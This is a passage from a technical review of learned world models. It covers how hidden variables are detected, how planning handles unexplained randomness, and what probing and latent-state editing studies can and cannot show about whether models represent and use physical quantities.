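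The sensor comparison requires someone who suspects which quantity is missing, a sensor that can measure it, and labelled failures. Kim and colleagues chose temperature and hidden rice because they expected a colour camera to miss them, and they acknowledge that such gaps are harder to identify in more complex environments. Labelled failures can also be expensive, and few developers could collect fifty car crashes the way they could collect fifty rice spills.

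### When identical trials turn out differently

Trials that look identical but have different outcomes may be a sign of a missing quantity, even if nobody suspects a particular one. For example, two PokeWorld objects that differ only in drag follow different paths from the same start under the same forces. An observer who had never heard of drag could see that something was missing from the description.

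The difficulty is that real randomness looks the same. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a benchmark of video games with added randomness, separate the two with the law of total variance. For an observation o, an action a, the true state s and the next state s′,

Var[s′ | o, a] = E[Var(s′ | s, a)] + Var(E[s′ | s, a]).

The first term on the right is the randomness that would remain if someone knew the true state. The second comes from different states that look alike. If the photographed ball moves to 3 or 1 with equal probability, plus a random jitter with a variance of 0.01, the total variance is 1.01, of which 0.01 comes from the jitter and 1 from the missing velocity. Repeated trials measure only the total. To separate the two parts, someone has to try out a candidate variable and see how much the variance falls.

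Whether an outcome counts as random depends on what somebody has measured. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates this with two classes that overlap when plotted by one feature and separate completely when a second is added. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) lists missing sensors, such as radar on a self-driving car, as a cause of apparent randomness. It also points out that leaving out a variable can make a model understate the uncertainty in some cases. Suppose that half of all floors are icy, that stopping distance has a variance of 4 on ice and 0 on dry floors, and that the average distance is the same on both. A model that doesn't distinguish them predicts a variance of 2 for every floor, which is half the true figure on ice.

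#### Two thousand pushes

*Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data* (Ma and Rodriguez, 2018) examines data from a robot that pushed a rectangular object 150 mm along a surface 2,000 times on each of four materials, always in the same way relative to the object. The paths spread out widely and on some surfaces fell into several clusters. One reasonable response is to model the scatter without explaining it. *A probabilistic data-driven model for planar pushing* (2017) does this by predicting both the average motion and its variance. The paper checks these predictions against 100 repetitions of each push.

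Ma and Rodriguez redrew the same paths relative to the room. Paths that began with the object facing different ways now bent in different directions and seldom crossed. The earlier plots had left out the object's orientation on the surface, which matters because the friction depends on direction, as it might on wood, along or across the grain. Ma and Rodriguez call the effect "state compression". They then fitted a curve that predicts how far the object turns from its initial orientation.

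| Surface | Error in predicted rotation without orientation | With orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Plywood | 4.74° | 2.07° |
| Polyurethane | 4.53° | 1.14° |
| ABS plastic | 3.21° | 2.99° |
| Delrin plastic | 1.28° | 1.28° |

Orientation accounts for about 81% of the variance in rotation on plywood and 94% on polyurethane, but 13% on ABS and none on Delrin. Ma and Rodriguez attribute much of the remaining scatter to wear and uneven surfaces. A simulation of plywood supports their explanation. Its 500 pushes followed a single path when friction was the same in all directions, but fanned out when friction depended on direction.

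Two features of this case made the discovery easier. The robot had recorded the orientation, and the analysts had only removed it by their choice of coordinates. The orientation also varied, because the robot dragged the object back after each push without straightening it. On ABS the object settled into one orientation for about 150 pushes and then into another, where it stayed. If the object had started every push in the same orientation, the scatter that revealed the missing variable would not have appeared. Close agreement between repeated trials can therefore mean that nothing is missing, or that the missing variable happened to stay constant. To find hidden variables, developers should vary the surroundings between repetitions, for example by using different rooms, tools and times of day.

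Statistical tests can also look for a missing variable without a guess about what it is. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, test whether the recorded state is enough to predict what follows, or whether earlier history still helps. A record of only the ball's position would fail this test, because its earlier positions help predict where it goes next. Such a test can show that something is missing, but not what. It also misses any quantity that has had no effect on the recorded history, such as a hidden crack in a ball before impact.

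### Planning around causes that nobody has identified

A developer who cannot find the cause of the scatter can still prepare for its effects. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may serve the egg properly or flip it over, depending on the egg's mass and the oil on the spatula, which the robot does not observe. A world model that predicts a probability distribution over next latent states can learn a wide distribution for this motion, because its training data contain both outcomes. The width of the distribution then reflects the effects of mass and oil, although the model has no variable for either.

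Their method, LUCID, chooses the action whose worst plausible outcome is least bad:

action = argmin over a of max over f in F(z,a) of E[J(z′)],

where J is the cost and the next latent state z′ follows a distribution f. The set F contains distributions that are close to the model's own prediction and that avoid latent states unlike those in the training data. Seo and Bajcsy set the limits of F from held-out recordings, and the results depend strongly on them. In a simulation of a car that unseen forces push off course, the method mistook 6.6% of unsafe states for safe ones and 2.3% of safe states for unsafe ones. Halving the permitted distance from the model's prediction raised the first figure to 27.1%, and doubling it raised the second to 73.3%.

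Another of their experiments shows how much hidden physics can matter. They replayed 100 successful runs of a simulated task in which a robot tilts one block to slide another onto a third. Each run was repeated with the same start and the same actions under 20 settings of mass, friction and bounciness. Only 10 of the 100 runs stayed free of failures in all 20 settings. An ordinary safety filter, which plans for the average prediction, raised this to 11, and LUCID raised it to 77. However, the share of replays that completed the task only rose from 33% to 34%. LUCID mostly turned failures into replays that ended in neither success nor failure, which again shows the drawback of being conservative.

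On a real robot, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. Bare and taped spatulas represented different amounts of oil in this test. When the robot used the same approach to choose among eight candidate action sequences, its success rate over 20 trials rose from 35% to 70%.

The method doesn't reveal where the spread comes from. When Seo and Bajcsy repeated the block task with fixed physics, so that the outcomes were no longer random, LUCID still reduced failures, in one comparison from 39% with the ordinary filter to 18%. The remaining uncertainty came from small differences in angle and position that the camera images barely showed, and from the model's own errors. The method is useful for a planner, which can guard against all these causes together, but less useful for deciding which sensor to buy.

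The approach also requires the model's spread to be wide enough, and Barsainyan and colleagues found a case where it was too narrow. They changed the game BankHeist so that the player's character occasionally jumped to another city, then repeated one action for 1,000 steps. The true variance rose by about 300, while the variance predicted by DreamerV3 and by STORM, another world model, rose by about 0.01 or less. The test was small, since a jump had a probability of 0.001 per step, or about one jump per 1,000 steps on average. But an accurate spread matters most for planning when hidden causes have rare effects.

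LUCID needs a model with an explicit probability distribution, so it does not work with video world models that generate frames by removing noise. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) offers a counterpart for those models. The future they predict depends on the random noise they start from, so a bad outcome with a 1% probability will be absent from ten random samples about 90% of the time. StressDream searches for starting noise that leads to an outcome described in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". A vision-language model scores how well each video matches the description, and a second score keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. This raised the share of serious outcomes detected from 54% to 94%, and the success rate of a robot's controller from 39% to 71%.

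The person who writes the description has to think of the spill, but not of its cause. Similarly, LUCID needs labelled examples of failure, but no list of hidden variables. Neither method can find an outcome that the world model has not learned to represent, so if no bag spilled in the recordings, the search is unlikely to find a spill.

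## What can be read from the model's internal state, and what does a failed reading prove?

A world model may predict a rolling ball correctly with or without an internal record of the ball's speed. Researchers usually check for one by testing whether a probe can read the speed from the latent state. A low score doesn't prove that the speed is missing, so probing for each quantity on a list isn't enough to find omissions. A high score also proves less than it seems to.

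### How researchers run a probing study

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, rendered 392 clips of a ball rolling in a straight line, covering eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions, so they knew the true motion in every clip. They passed the clips through two video models and recorded the activations after each layer. V-JEPA 2 had learned to predict the embeddings of hidden patches, and VideoMAE-v2 had learned to reconstruct their pixels. The researchers kept both models frozen, because further training could have added the motion information they were looking for.

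A linear probe predicts the quantity as a weighted sum of the internal numbers z₁ to z_d:

ŷ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b.

Training a linear probe adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. A nonlinear probe has one or two hidden layers and can also read quantities that a weighted sum cannot. Joseph and colleagues trained their probes on four fifths of the clips and tested them on the rest, repeating this until each fifth had been the test set. The smallest V-JEPA 2 in the study has 1,024 internal numbers per layer after averaging over patches, so with fewer than 400 clips, a linear probe could fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones. Only its score on unseen clips is therefore informative.

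Researchers then need to know what score the procedure gives when there is nothing to find, and one control is to shuffle the training labels. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, used pairs of similar videos, only one of which shows a physically plausible event. Their strongest probe for V-JEPA 2 judged both videos correctly in 94% of pairs when trained on correct labels and in 9% when trained on shuffled ones. A probe can score below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each video if it often gives both videos in a pair the same answer, since one of those answers is always wrong.

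This drop doesn't establish Punzo and colleagues' claim that the high score comes from more than the power of the probe, because a probe powerful enough to work out the physics for itself would also fail after training on meaningless labels. A better control is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. If the probe does equally well there, training the network contributed nothing to the score. This baseline can be high, as in Tan and colleagues' untrained network, from which a probe could read force with an R-squared of 0.91.

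### A false negative on an Othello board

The best-known mistaken conclusion from a low probe score concerns the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million random games, without showing it a board. They then used probes to try to read from the model's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of the squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes cut the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the untrained network. The team concluded that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form.

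Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels were the problem, because the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe using these labels classified 99.6% of the squares correctly, compared with about 75% using black and white.

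A linear probe for colour can fail even if the model perfectly stores whether a disc is "mine" or "yours". Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is the product m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white, and no weighted sum of m and t has the right sign in all four cases. Both teams also edited the stored board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

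### When does a reading count as a model of the world?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set out criteria for this kind of claim. They use "world model" for a representation of the world inside a network, which need not predict the effects of actions. Let w be the true situation, x the observation of it and z the network's latent state. The network contains a world model if

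g(z) = φ(w),

where φ(w) is the aspect of the world in question, such as the ball's speed, and g is a simple function. Researchers must decide in advance what counts as simple, because a sufficiently complicated g could do all the work itself. The equality need only hold approximately.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. One is that the representation must be learned, meaning that no equally simple function could recover the same quantity directly from the input. Suppose a model receives the ball's last two positions, p₁ and p₂. The velocity, p₂ − p₁, is already a weighted sum of the inputs, so finding it in the latent state with a linear probe shows nothing about what training achieved. If the input and the latent state differ greatly in size, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest comparing the result with one from a random network, following John Hewitt and Percy Liang.

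To count as "emergent", the quantity must also not be a simple function of the model's output. If developers trained a model to output damage, finding damage in its latent state is no surprise. This condition matters for debates about what networks discover unaided, but much less for finding omissions. A user who wants a robot to avoid breaking glasses doesn't mind if the developers deliberately made the model represent damage.

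A representation is causal if the network's output depends on it. A network could store speed in a part of its latent state that no later layer uses, and that representation would not be causal. The paper also includes local world models, which hold only for some situations, so a good reading on rendered balls may not carry over to street scenes. A world model can meet all the criteria without being complete. One of the paper's examples is a network with a single neuron that tracks the sentiment of product reviews, which meets the definition but leaves out nearly everything else about the world.

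It is easy to neglect checking whether a successful probe result is trivial. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained linear probes on a 12-layer VideoMAE to distinguish possible from impossible events. Accuracy was 69.8% after the first layer and 70.1% at the best layer. Alam describes a region of early and middle layers that represents physical plausibility, but the scores fit a simpler explanation equally well: the useful cues were available almost immediately, and later layers added nothing measurable. A comparison with an untrained network could show whether training contributed anything. Alam also shifted the latent state in the direction of the probe's weights, but judged the effect by the probe's own score, which such a shift necessarily changes.

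### What probes have found in video encoders

Joseph and colleagues found that the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration were readable from the earliest layers, but its direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through (between layers 7 and 8 of 24 in the smallest V-JEPA 2). Possible and impossible events also became distinguishable at about that depth, where the accuracy of linear probes on V-JEPA 2 rose from chance (about 50%) to between 85% and 95%. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller ones did not reliably show one.

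Information about direction is spread across many components of the latent state. After training one linear probe for direction, the researchers removed the component it had used and trained another on what remained. They could repeat this 40 to 50 times before the score fell to chance. Results were weaker in videos with several moving objects, where the score rose at the same depth but the R-squared for an object's motion stayed below 0.4.

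Punzo and colleagues compared three kinds of probe on six models. The linear probe and a small nonlinear one received the average over all patches and moments of a video. An attentive probe received the whole sequence and could compare one moment with another. The table shows the results for three models, each at its best layer. In the Minimal Video Pairs test, the probe had to judge both videos of a pair correctly. In IntPhys 2, it had to rate both possible clips of a scene above both impossible ones, which a random ranking achieves one time in six.

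| Test and model | Linear | Small nonlinear | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Video Pairs: V-JEPA 2 | 47.9% | 86.3% | 94.4% |
| Minimal Video Pairs: VideoMAE | 35.8% | 64.7% | 91.9% |
| Minimal Video Pairs: LTX-Video | 50.2% | 68.6% | 83.0% |
| IntPhys 2: V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 54.2% | 66.0% |
| IntPhys 2: VideoMAE | 31.4% | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| IntPhys 2: LTX-Video | 49.7% | 45.1% | 48.4% |

The choice of probe can change which of two models appears to leave out more physics. LTX-Video, which generates video, scores above V-JEPA 2 on both tests with linear probes but below it on both with attentive probes.

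The team also tested whether the probes relied on motion. Shuffling the frames of the test videos lowered the attentive probe's score for V-JEPA 2 on the video pairs from 94% to 64%, and repeating a single frame lowered it to about 22%. Part of this fall may have occurred because the probe had trained only on normal videos. On IntPhys 2, however, the attentive probe scored 61% for V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version, whether or not the frames were shuffled. This is odd because the benchmark tests whether objects move and persist as they should, which depends on the order of events.

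### Why a high score can mislead

An attentive probe receives the patches from every moment and can itself learn to compare them. A score of 94% therefore shows that the latent state contains the evidence, but not that the model had already combined it. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's greater capacity makes its gains hard to interpret.

A probe may also read something that only correlates with the quantity it is meant to measure. Suppose larger balls in a dataset are usually heavier, with a correlation of 0.9 between size and mass. A linear probe that can read only size will predict mass with an R-squared of 0.9² = 0.81. Adding large hollow balls will make the score fall sharply, because the model never represented mass.

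Joseph and colleagues' clips have this problem in a less obvious form. Every clip lasts two thirds of a second and the ball moves at a constant speed, so speed is always proportional to distance covered, and a probe for speed may be reading distance. In a second set of 280 clips, the ball starts at rest and accelerates steadily. The ball's average speed is ½aT, where a is the acceleration and T is the clip length, so average speed is proportional to a. The team concludes that the encoder can extract acceleration without first working out velocity. But a probe that read only average speed would predict acceleration perfectly in these clips, so the experiment cannot show which of the two the probe is reading. Clips with varied starting speeds and lengths could show this.

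### Why a low score can mislead

The Othello model stored the board in a form that the first linear probes could not read. Similarly, early layers of V-JEPA 2 contain signals about the rolling ball's direction, but these are tied to particular places in the frame. A probe trained on one half of the frame did not work well on the other half until about a third of the way through the network. A low score in an early layer therefore means that the direction isn't yet in a form the probe can use across the whole frame. Probing only the last layer can also mislead, because the signs of impossible events were weaker there than in the middle layers.

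Too little data can have the same effect. For IntPhys 2, Punzo and colleagues had 151 scenes for training and 51 for testing, so a single test scene changes the score by about two percentage points. The attentive probe's score for V-JEPA 2 had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs that differed only in their random seed, so a low score from a single run could easily be mistaken for an omission.

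A failed reading is stronger evidence that a model lacks a quantity if the same kind of probe succeeds on a model known to contain it. Vakalis's experiment with the hidden coefficient comes close to this, because a probe could read the coefficient once the model had to predict it. The original models might still have stored it in some other form.

A quantity can be proved absent from the latent state only when two situations that differ in that quantity produce exactly the same latent state, because no probe can then distinguish them. This happens if the sensors record the same thing in both situations, as with a crack hidden inside a ball. If the recordings differ even slightly, the latent states usually do too, and a more elaborate probe might detect the difference. For most quantities, a low score therefore shows at most that this kind of probe could not read them from the layers tested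 with the amount of data used.

Even a perfect probe would test only for the quantity researchers chose. Joseph and colleagues probed for speed, direction, acceleration and impossible events, but not for contact or force, so a robotics team can't learn from their results whether these encoders represent grip.

### Methods that need no names in advance

Some methods first look for patterns in the latent state and name them later. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) sorted V-JEPA 2's patch vectors into eight groups by similarity, without using labels, and treated each group as a symbol. Liu then compared how often the symbols occurred in pairs of activities that differ in some physical respect, such as archery and bowling, which differ in grip angle.

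The same symbol dominated in all five activities. It was the main symbol for nearly all archery videos, about 90% of bowling videos and about 70% of marching videos. Liu reports that the symbols carry 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the activity (the published frequencies imply slightly more, up to about 0.17). Telling two equally common activities apart takes 1 bit. He reports odds of less than one in ten billion that the difference between marching and archery arose by chance.

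These odds count each patch as a separate piece of evidence, although a video contains 1,568 of them. The study had about ten videos per activity, so the 10% of bowling videos with another main symbol is a single video, and the marching figure is three videos. If the labels of ten marching and ten archery videos were shuffled, all three unusual videos would end up under the same activity 21% of the time, so chance is a plausible explanation. Liu acknowledges that the patches are not independent and leaves a label-shuffling test to future work. Archery and bowling also differ in more than grip, because archery takes place at an outdoor range and bowling in a bowling alley.

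Sparse autoencoders give a much more detailed breakdown. A single internal number in a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder therefore learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each vector of internal numbers x from only a few of them:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features. Suppose x is (3, 3) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two directions can rebuild x together, but the third can do so almost exactly on its own, with a strength of about 4.2. If the same combination keeps recurring in the data, it may correspond to something in the world. A person then looks at when the feature is active and tries to say what it represents.

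In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) applied this method to Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that predicts the behaviour of fluids and similar materials. They studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and form whirls. They extracted 22,528 features from the 2,816 internal numbers of a single layer in the middle of the network. At most 32 features could be active for any one patch of fluid.

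Nobody could inspect so many features by hand, so the team ranked them by how closely their total activity followed enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is spinning:

ℰ = ∫ ω² dx,

where ω is the local rate of spin. The method had needed no names to find the features, but the researchers needed one to decide which to look at.

The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over one simulation, where 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together. The team set the threshold for a significant correlation at 0.30 by shuffling the enstrophy values in time. About 10% of the features exceeded it according to the paper's text, or 6% according to a caption, so enstrophy is little help in picking out the important ones. The threshold is also probably too low, because two unrelated quantities that both drift upwards during a simulation will have a high rank correlation,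 and shuffling removes that drift.

Some features seemed to match visible structures in the flow. One was active along the right side of a channel between layers of fluid, and others picked out particular columns of fluid early in two simulations. As the flow developed, the features usually stopped following the structures they had seemed to represent. In a third simulation, even the top-ranked features showed no coherent pattern. The cause could be Walrus, the choice of layer or the autoencoder.

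An ordinary comparison of Walrus's predictions with the simulation showed that Walrus produced too much fine structure. The error was too small to see in a picture of a single step but was visible in a plot of energy at different scales. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald looked for a connection between such errors and the features, and concluded that the relationship remains unclear.

### Why a catalogue of features is not a list of omissions

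Even if someone labeled all 22,528 features and found none for sound waves, Walrus might still represent them. Walrus's training data included acoustics, but the autoencoder learned its features from shear flow, where sound waves would not be expected. Walrus might also represent them in another layer, or across several features with other labels.

The autoencoder can also omit variables, for much the same reason as the model it examines. It is trained to minimise the squared error in rebuilding the model's internal numbers, so leaving out a quantity that accounts for a thousandth of their variation raises the error by only that much. A variable that had little effect on the world model's loss, and is only weakly represented in its latent state, could easily be missing from the catalogue. Searching the catalogue therefore cannot show whether the model leaves out a suspected quantity, whereas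 a hand-written simulator can be checked for omissions by reading its list of variables.

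## Does the model use and correctly update what a probe finds?

A probe can read a ball's speed correctly from a world model's latent state even when the model predicts the wrong path. The layers that produce the prediction may not use the speed that the probe reads, or they may use it but update it wrongly, so that the predicted ball slows down while the real one keeps rolling. A variable that matters to the question is still omitted if the model stores it but doesn't use it, and a probe alone cannot detect this kind of omission.

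### Why a readable variable can go unused

Liao and Cao trained a network to predict a pendulum's next angle and speed from its current angle and speed. A linear probe could read the pendulum's energy from the network's latent state with an R-squared of 1.00. They then replaced the latent state's component along the probe's weights with the component from a pendulum with a different energy. The prediction hardly changed, and the small changes had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the difference in energy. The network doesn't need the energy, because the angle and speed already determine what happens next.

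Liao and Cao also trained a new output, on the same internal numbers, to predict how far the pendulum would swing. Overwriting the energy then changed this prediction as it should, with a correlation of 0.97. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a model uses a variable. But how far the pendulum swings depends on its energy, so an output trained to predict it would almost have to use energy, and the 0.97 mainly confirms that the overwriting works. The near-zero result may also understate how much the original network uses energy, since the network could hold copies of it in other directions.

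The same test gave a similar result on Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid model with 158 million parameters. A probe could read kinetic energy with an R-squared of 0.92, but overwriting it had almost no effect on the model's own prediction (a correlation of 0.06).

A model that encodes a variable but doesn't use it can fail on unfamiliar data. In another of Liao and Cao's experiments, probes could read the relevant variable perfectly in all twelve models. Six relied instead on a misleading shortcut in the training data, and their accuracy fell to 0.14 on unfamiliar data, while the other six scored 1.00. A measure based on overwriting separated the two groups. It had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy, but because the groups were so distinct, this is little evidence that the measure could rank models that differ less.

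Editing a model's latent state can change its prediction in the wrong way, so a test should also check that the change is correct. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) shifted the latent state of IRIS, a world model of Atari games, along the directions that probes had found for the ball and paddle in Breakout. Larger shifts produced larger changes in the predictions, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang measured only the size of these changes, so an edit that moved the predicted ball the wrong way would have counted as much as a correct one. Checking the direction requires knowing how the prediction should have changed after the edit.

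### Editing a model as if it were a simulator

In a hand-written simulator, a user can move a ball and the next frame shows it in its new place. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested whether a learned model has this property, which they call editability. They edited the model's latent state, made the matching edit in the true simulator, and compared the next step each produced.

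They used two kinds of environment. One was Othello, in which a player must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. They also trained models on three simpler games:

- **Adjacent placement with flips.** A player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and trapped discs still flip.
- **Adjacent placement without flips.** A disc keeps its colour for the whole game.
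- **Ordinary placement without flips.** Every game fills the same chequerboard pattern, so the square determines the colour of the disc on it.

The other environment, Rayworld, is closer to video. Two discs move at constant velocity across a flat area. An observer at a fixed point sends out 128 rays, and each ray records the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it hits neither. Each frame is therefore a row of 128 brightness values and never directly gives the distance to a disc. Some versions use fewer rays, and in one called "blink" the discs vanish for up to 12 frames at a time.

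The models were all transformers with about 25 million parameters and differed only in their input and output layers. Each closed at least 99% of the gap between a guess that ignores the history and the best possible prediction, so poor prediction cannot explain the failed edits.

#### Three ways to make an edit

Probe inversion makes the smallest change to the latent state z that moves a linear probe's reading from its present value ŝ to the target s*:

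z* = z + αW⁺(s* − ŝ).

W⁺ turns a change in the reading into a change in the latent state, and α sets the step size. Suppose the latent state is (1, 1) and the probe adds the two numbers, giving a reading of 2. To obtain a reading of 4 with α = 1, probe inversion adds 1 to each number, giving (2, 2).

Gradient steering uses a nonlinear probe. It takes 100 small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the difference between the probe's reading and the target, and repeats this at later layers.

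The inverse map is a small network trained in the opposite direction from a probe. It takes a simulator state s* and predicts the corresponding latent state, z* = g(s*). The researchers overwrite the model's latent state at one layer with this prediction, then run the remaining layers. They trained all the probes and inverse maps on ordinary examples, without using the results of any edits.

#### How the edits were scored

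An edit in Othello flipped one disc after 20 moves, and an edit in Rayworld moved one disc to a random position. The main score, the Edit Index, covers only the part of the output that the edit should change:

Edit Index = (d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + d₁),

where d₀ is the distance from the model's prediction to the original world's next step, and d₁ is its distance to the edited world's next step. Suppose a disc should now appear on two rays, changing their values from 0 to 0.8, and the model predicts 0.6 for both. Then d₀ is 0.6, d₁ is 0.2 and the index is 0.5. A perfect edit scores +1, and a prediction that matches the original world scores −1.

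A second score, Edit Fidelity, measures whether the edit has spoiled the rest of the output. It is the share of the total error, measured against the edited world, that the edit removes. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if the index is at least 0.4 and the fidelity at least 0.25. The table shows the average index over 1,000 edits per environment. The probe score is the share of a simple guess's error that a linear probe removes.

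| Environment | Probe score | Probe inversion | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello: ordinary rules | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello: adjacent placement, flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello: adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello: ordinary placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld: 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
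| Rayworld: blink | 0.907 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |
| Rayworld: 8 rays | 0.886 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |
| Rayworld: 5 rays | 0.850 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |

The probes did well in every game, but the results of editing varied widely. Probes scored perfectly in only one game, and every editor failed almost completely there. A probe gets the same score in that game on an untrained network, because the list of occupied squares is enough to work out every disc's colour. An edit that replaces a white disc with a black one creates a board that appeared in no training game, so the model had no chance to learn what should follow.

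A model may use a variable even when attempts to edit it fail. With adjacent placement and no flips, the legal moves still depend on colour, and the model predicts them almost perfectly, yet no editor succeeded in the main test. Brodjian and colleagues then fitted an inverse map only to positions after 20 moves, and the map's index rose to +0.86. The map also worked at nearby steps when the same player was about to move, but failed when the other player was. The model evidently used colour in a form that the more general editors could not reproduce.

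#### Control without a stored position

In Rayworld, probe inversion can make the probe read exactly the new position while the predicted frame hardly changes. The inverse map does move the disc, but this doesn't show that the model uses a variable for the disc's position to draw the frame.

To see what the inverse map was changing, Brodjian and colleagues passed the latent state after each of the eight blocks of layers directly to the output layer. A rough version of the next frame appeared after the third block and most of the final version after the fifth. The inverse map began to work at about the same depth, so it seems to insert a partly formed frame into the model. In the Othello model under ordinary rules, by contrast, the inverse map succeeds only after the fourth and fifth blocks, where the model appears to assemble the board before working out the legal moves.

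Steering improved when the researchers replaced exact positions with categories based on how a disc appears to the observer. With 8 rays, gradient steering reached an index of +0.46 using these categories, compared with −0.07 using exact positions. This also suggests that the model uses appearances more than positions on a map.

Edits to a transformer can also wear off after one frame. In 32 Rayworld cases, an inverse-map edit scored +0.61 on the next frame but −0.63 on the one after. At each new step the model attends to the original frames, nearly all of which show the disc on its old path. The edit lasted when Brodjian and colleagues rewrote the earlier frames to agree with it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studies whether a small edit can sustain an altered rollout, but Brodjian and colleagues note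 that its method needs examples of altered trajectories for training.

### Why a model's summary may not match an engineer's variables

Brodjian and colleagues explain these differences with causal states, which Shalizi and Crutchfield define in *Computational Mechanics* (2001). Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give every possible future the same probability. The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that allows predictions as good as those from the whole past. For a system that receives inputs, such as a robot's actions, two histories x and x′ share a causal state if

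P(future | x, u) = P(future | x′, u) for every allowed sequence of future inputs u.

For example, suppose earlier pushes have revealed that one ball is heavy and another is light. Both balls now roll freely, with the same position and velocity. If nothing will push them again and their masses don't affect how they roll, their futures are identical, so an ideal predictor can discard their masses. If a robot may push them, their futures can differ, so the predictor must keep the masses. An engineer would list mass as a variable in both cases.

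This fits the Othello results. Under the ordinary rules, the legal moves depend on the colours of discs across the board, which keep changing, so a simpler summary that predicts equally well is hard to find. When the disc on each square always has the same colour, a model needs to store only which squares are occupied. For Rayworld, Brodjian and colleagues suggest that the model shifts its recent frames along and refines the result, without first computing the discs' positions on the flat area.

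The Rayworld explanation is still a hypothesis. Causal states specify which histories a model must distinguish, but not how it stores the differences. Probes can read the discs' positions quite well, so the model hasn't discarded them. A transformer can also attend to earlier frames, so it has less need to summarize them in a compact state.

Brodjian and colleagues tested their explanation by drawing each frame from a different viewpoint. The model had to form a latent state before learning the next viewpoint, then draw the next frame from that state alone. With 8 rays, the index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for probe inversion and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering. With 128 rays, it reached only +0.20 and +0.14. Both editing methods failed when the model could look back at the whole history after learning the viewpoint, so an unknown viewpoint is not enough by itself. Without a test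 of a model with restricted memory and a fixed viewpoint, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the memory restriction alone.

Future actions are also inputs to a world model. A model trained on many possible actions from similar situations is more likely to keep the variables that affect those actions' results, because a model trained on one fixed routine may predict that routine perfectly without them.

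### Does the latent state evolve as the world does?

Brodjian and colleagues scored only the next step, but a planner may depend on many steps. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, followed the effects of edits for up to 25 steps in TD-MPC2, which they trained on a simulated pendulum. They compared the change in the model's predicted path with the change in the simulator's path. A relative error of 0 is perfect, and a model that predicted no effect from the edit would score 1.

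Across seven training settings, with five models each, the average error was 0.84 to 1.05 after 5 steps, 1.29 to 1.61 after 10 and 1.73 to 2.27 after 25. By this measure, the longer predictions were worse than predicting no effect. However, Francisco and colleagues made these edits in states outside the training data and used a linear map to translate latent states into observations, so some of the error may come from poor training coverage or from the map.

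Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, measure updating without making edits. Let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces for a true state s, f the true rule for how the state changes under an action a, and f̂ the rule that the model has learned. They call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions:

1. **The dynamics agree.** Predicting from the encoded state gives the same result as letting the world change and then encoding it: f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)).
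2. **The state is preserved.** Two different true states never have the same latent state.

Suppose an encoder doubles a ball's position and velocity. A ball at position 2 with velocity 1 has the latent state (4, 2). One second later, the ball is at position 3 with the same velocity, which the encoder represents as (6, 2). The model meets the first condition here if it predicts (6, 2) from (4, 2). If it predicts (5, 2), it has updated the position wrongly, even though a probe could read the initial position and velocity perfectly.

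Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduce latent rollout consistency to measure the first condition. The model receives the start of a recording and the actions that follow, and predicts its latent state H steps ahead without seeing new observations. The encoder separately produces a latent state from the real observations up to that step. The consistency score is the R-squared between the two latent states over many recordings, as a percentage.

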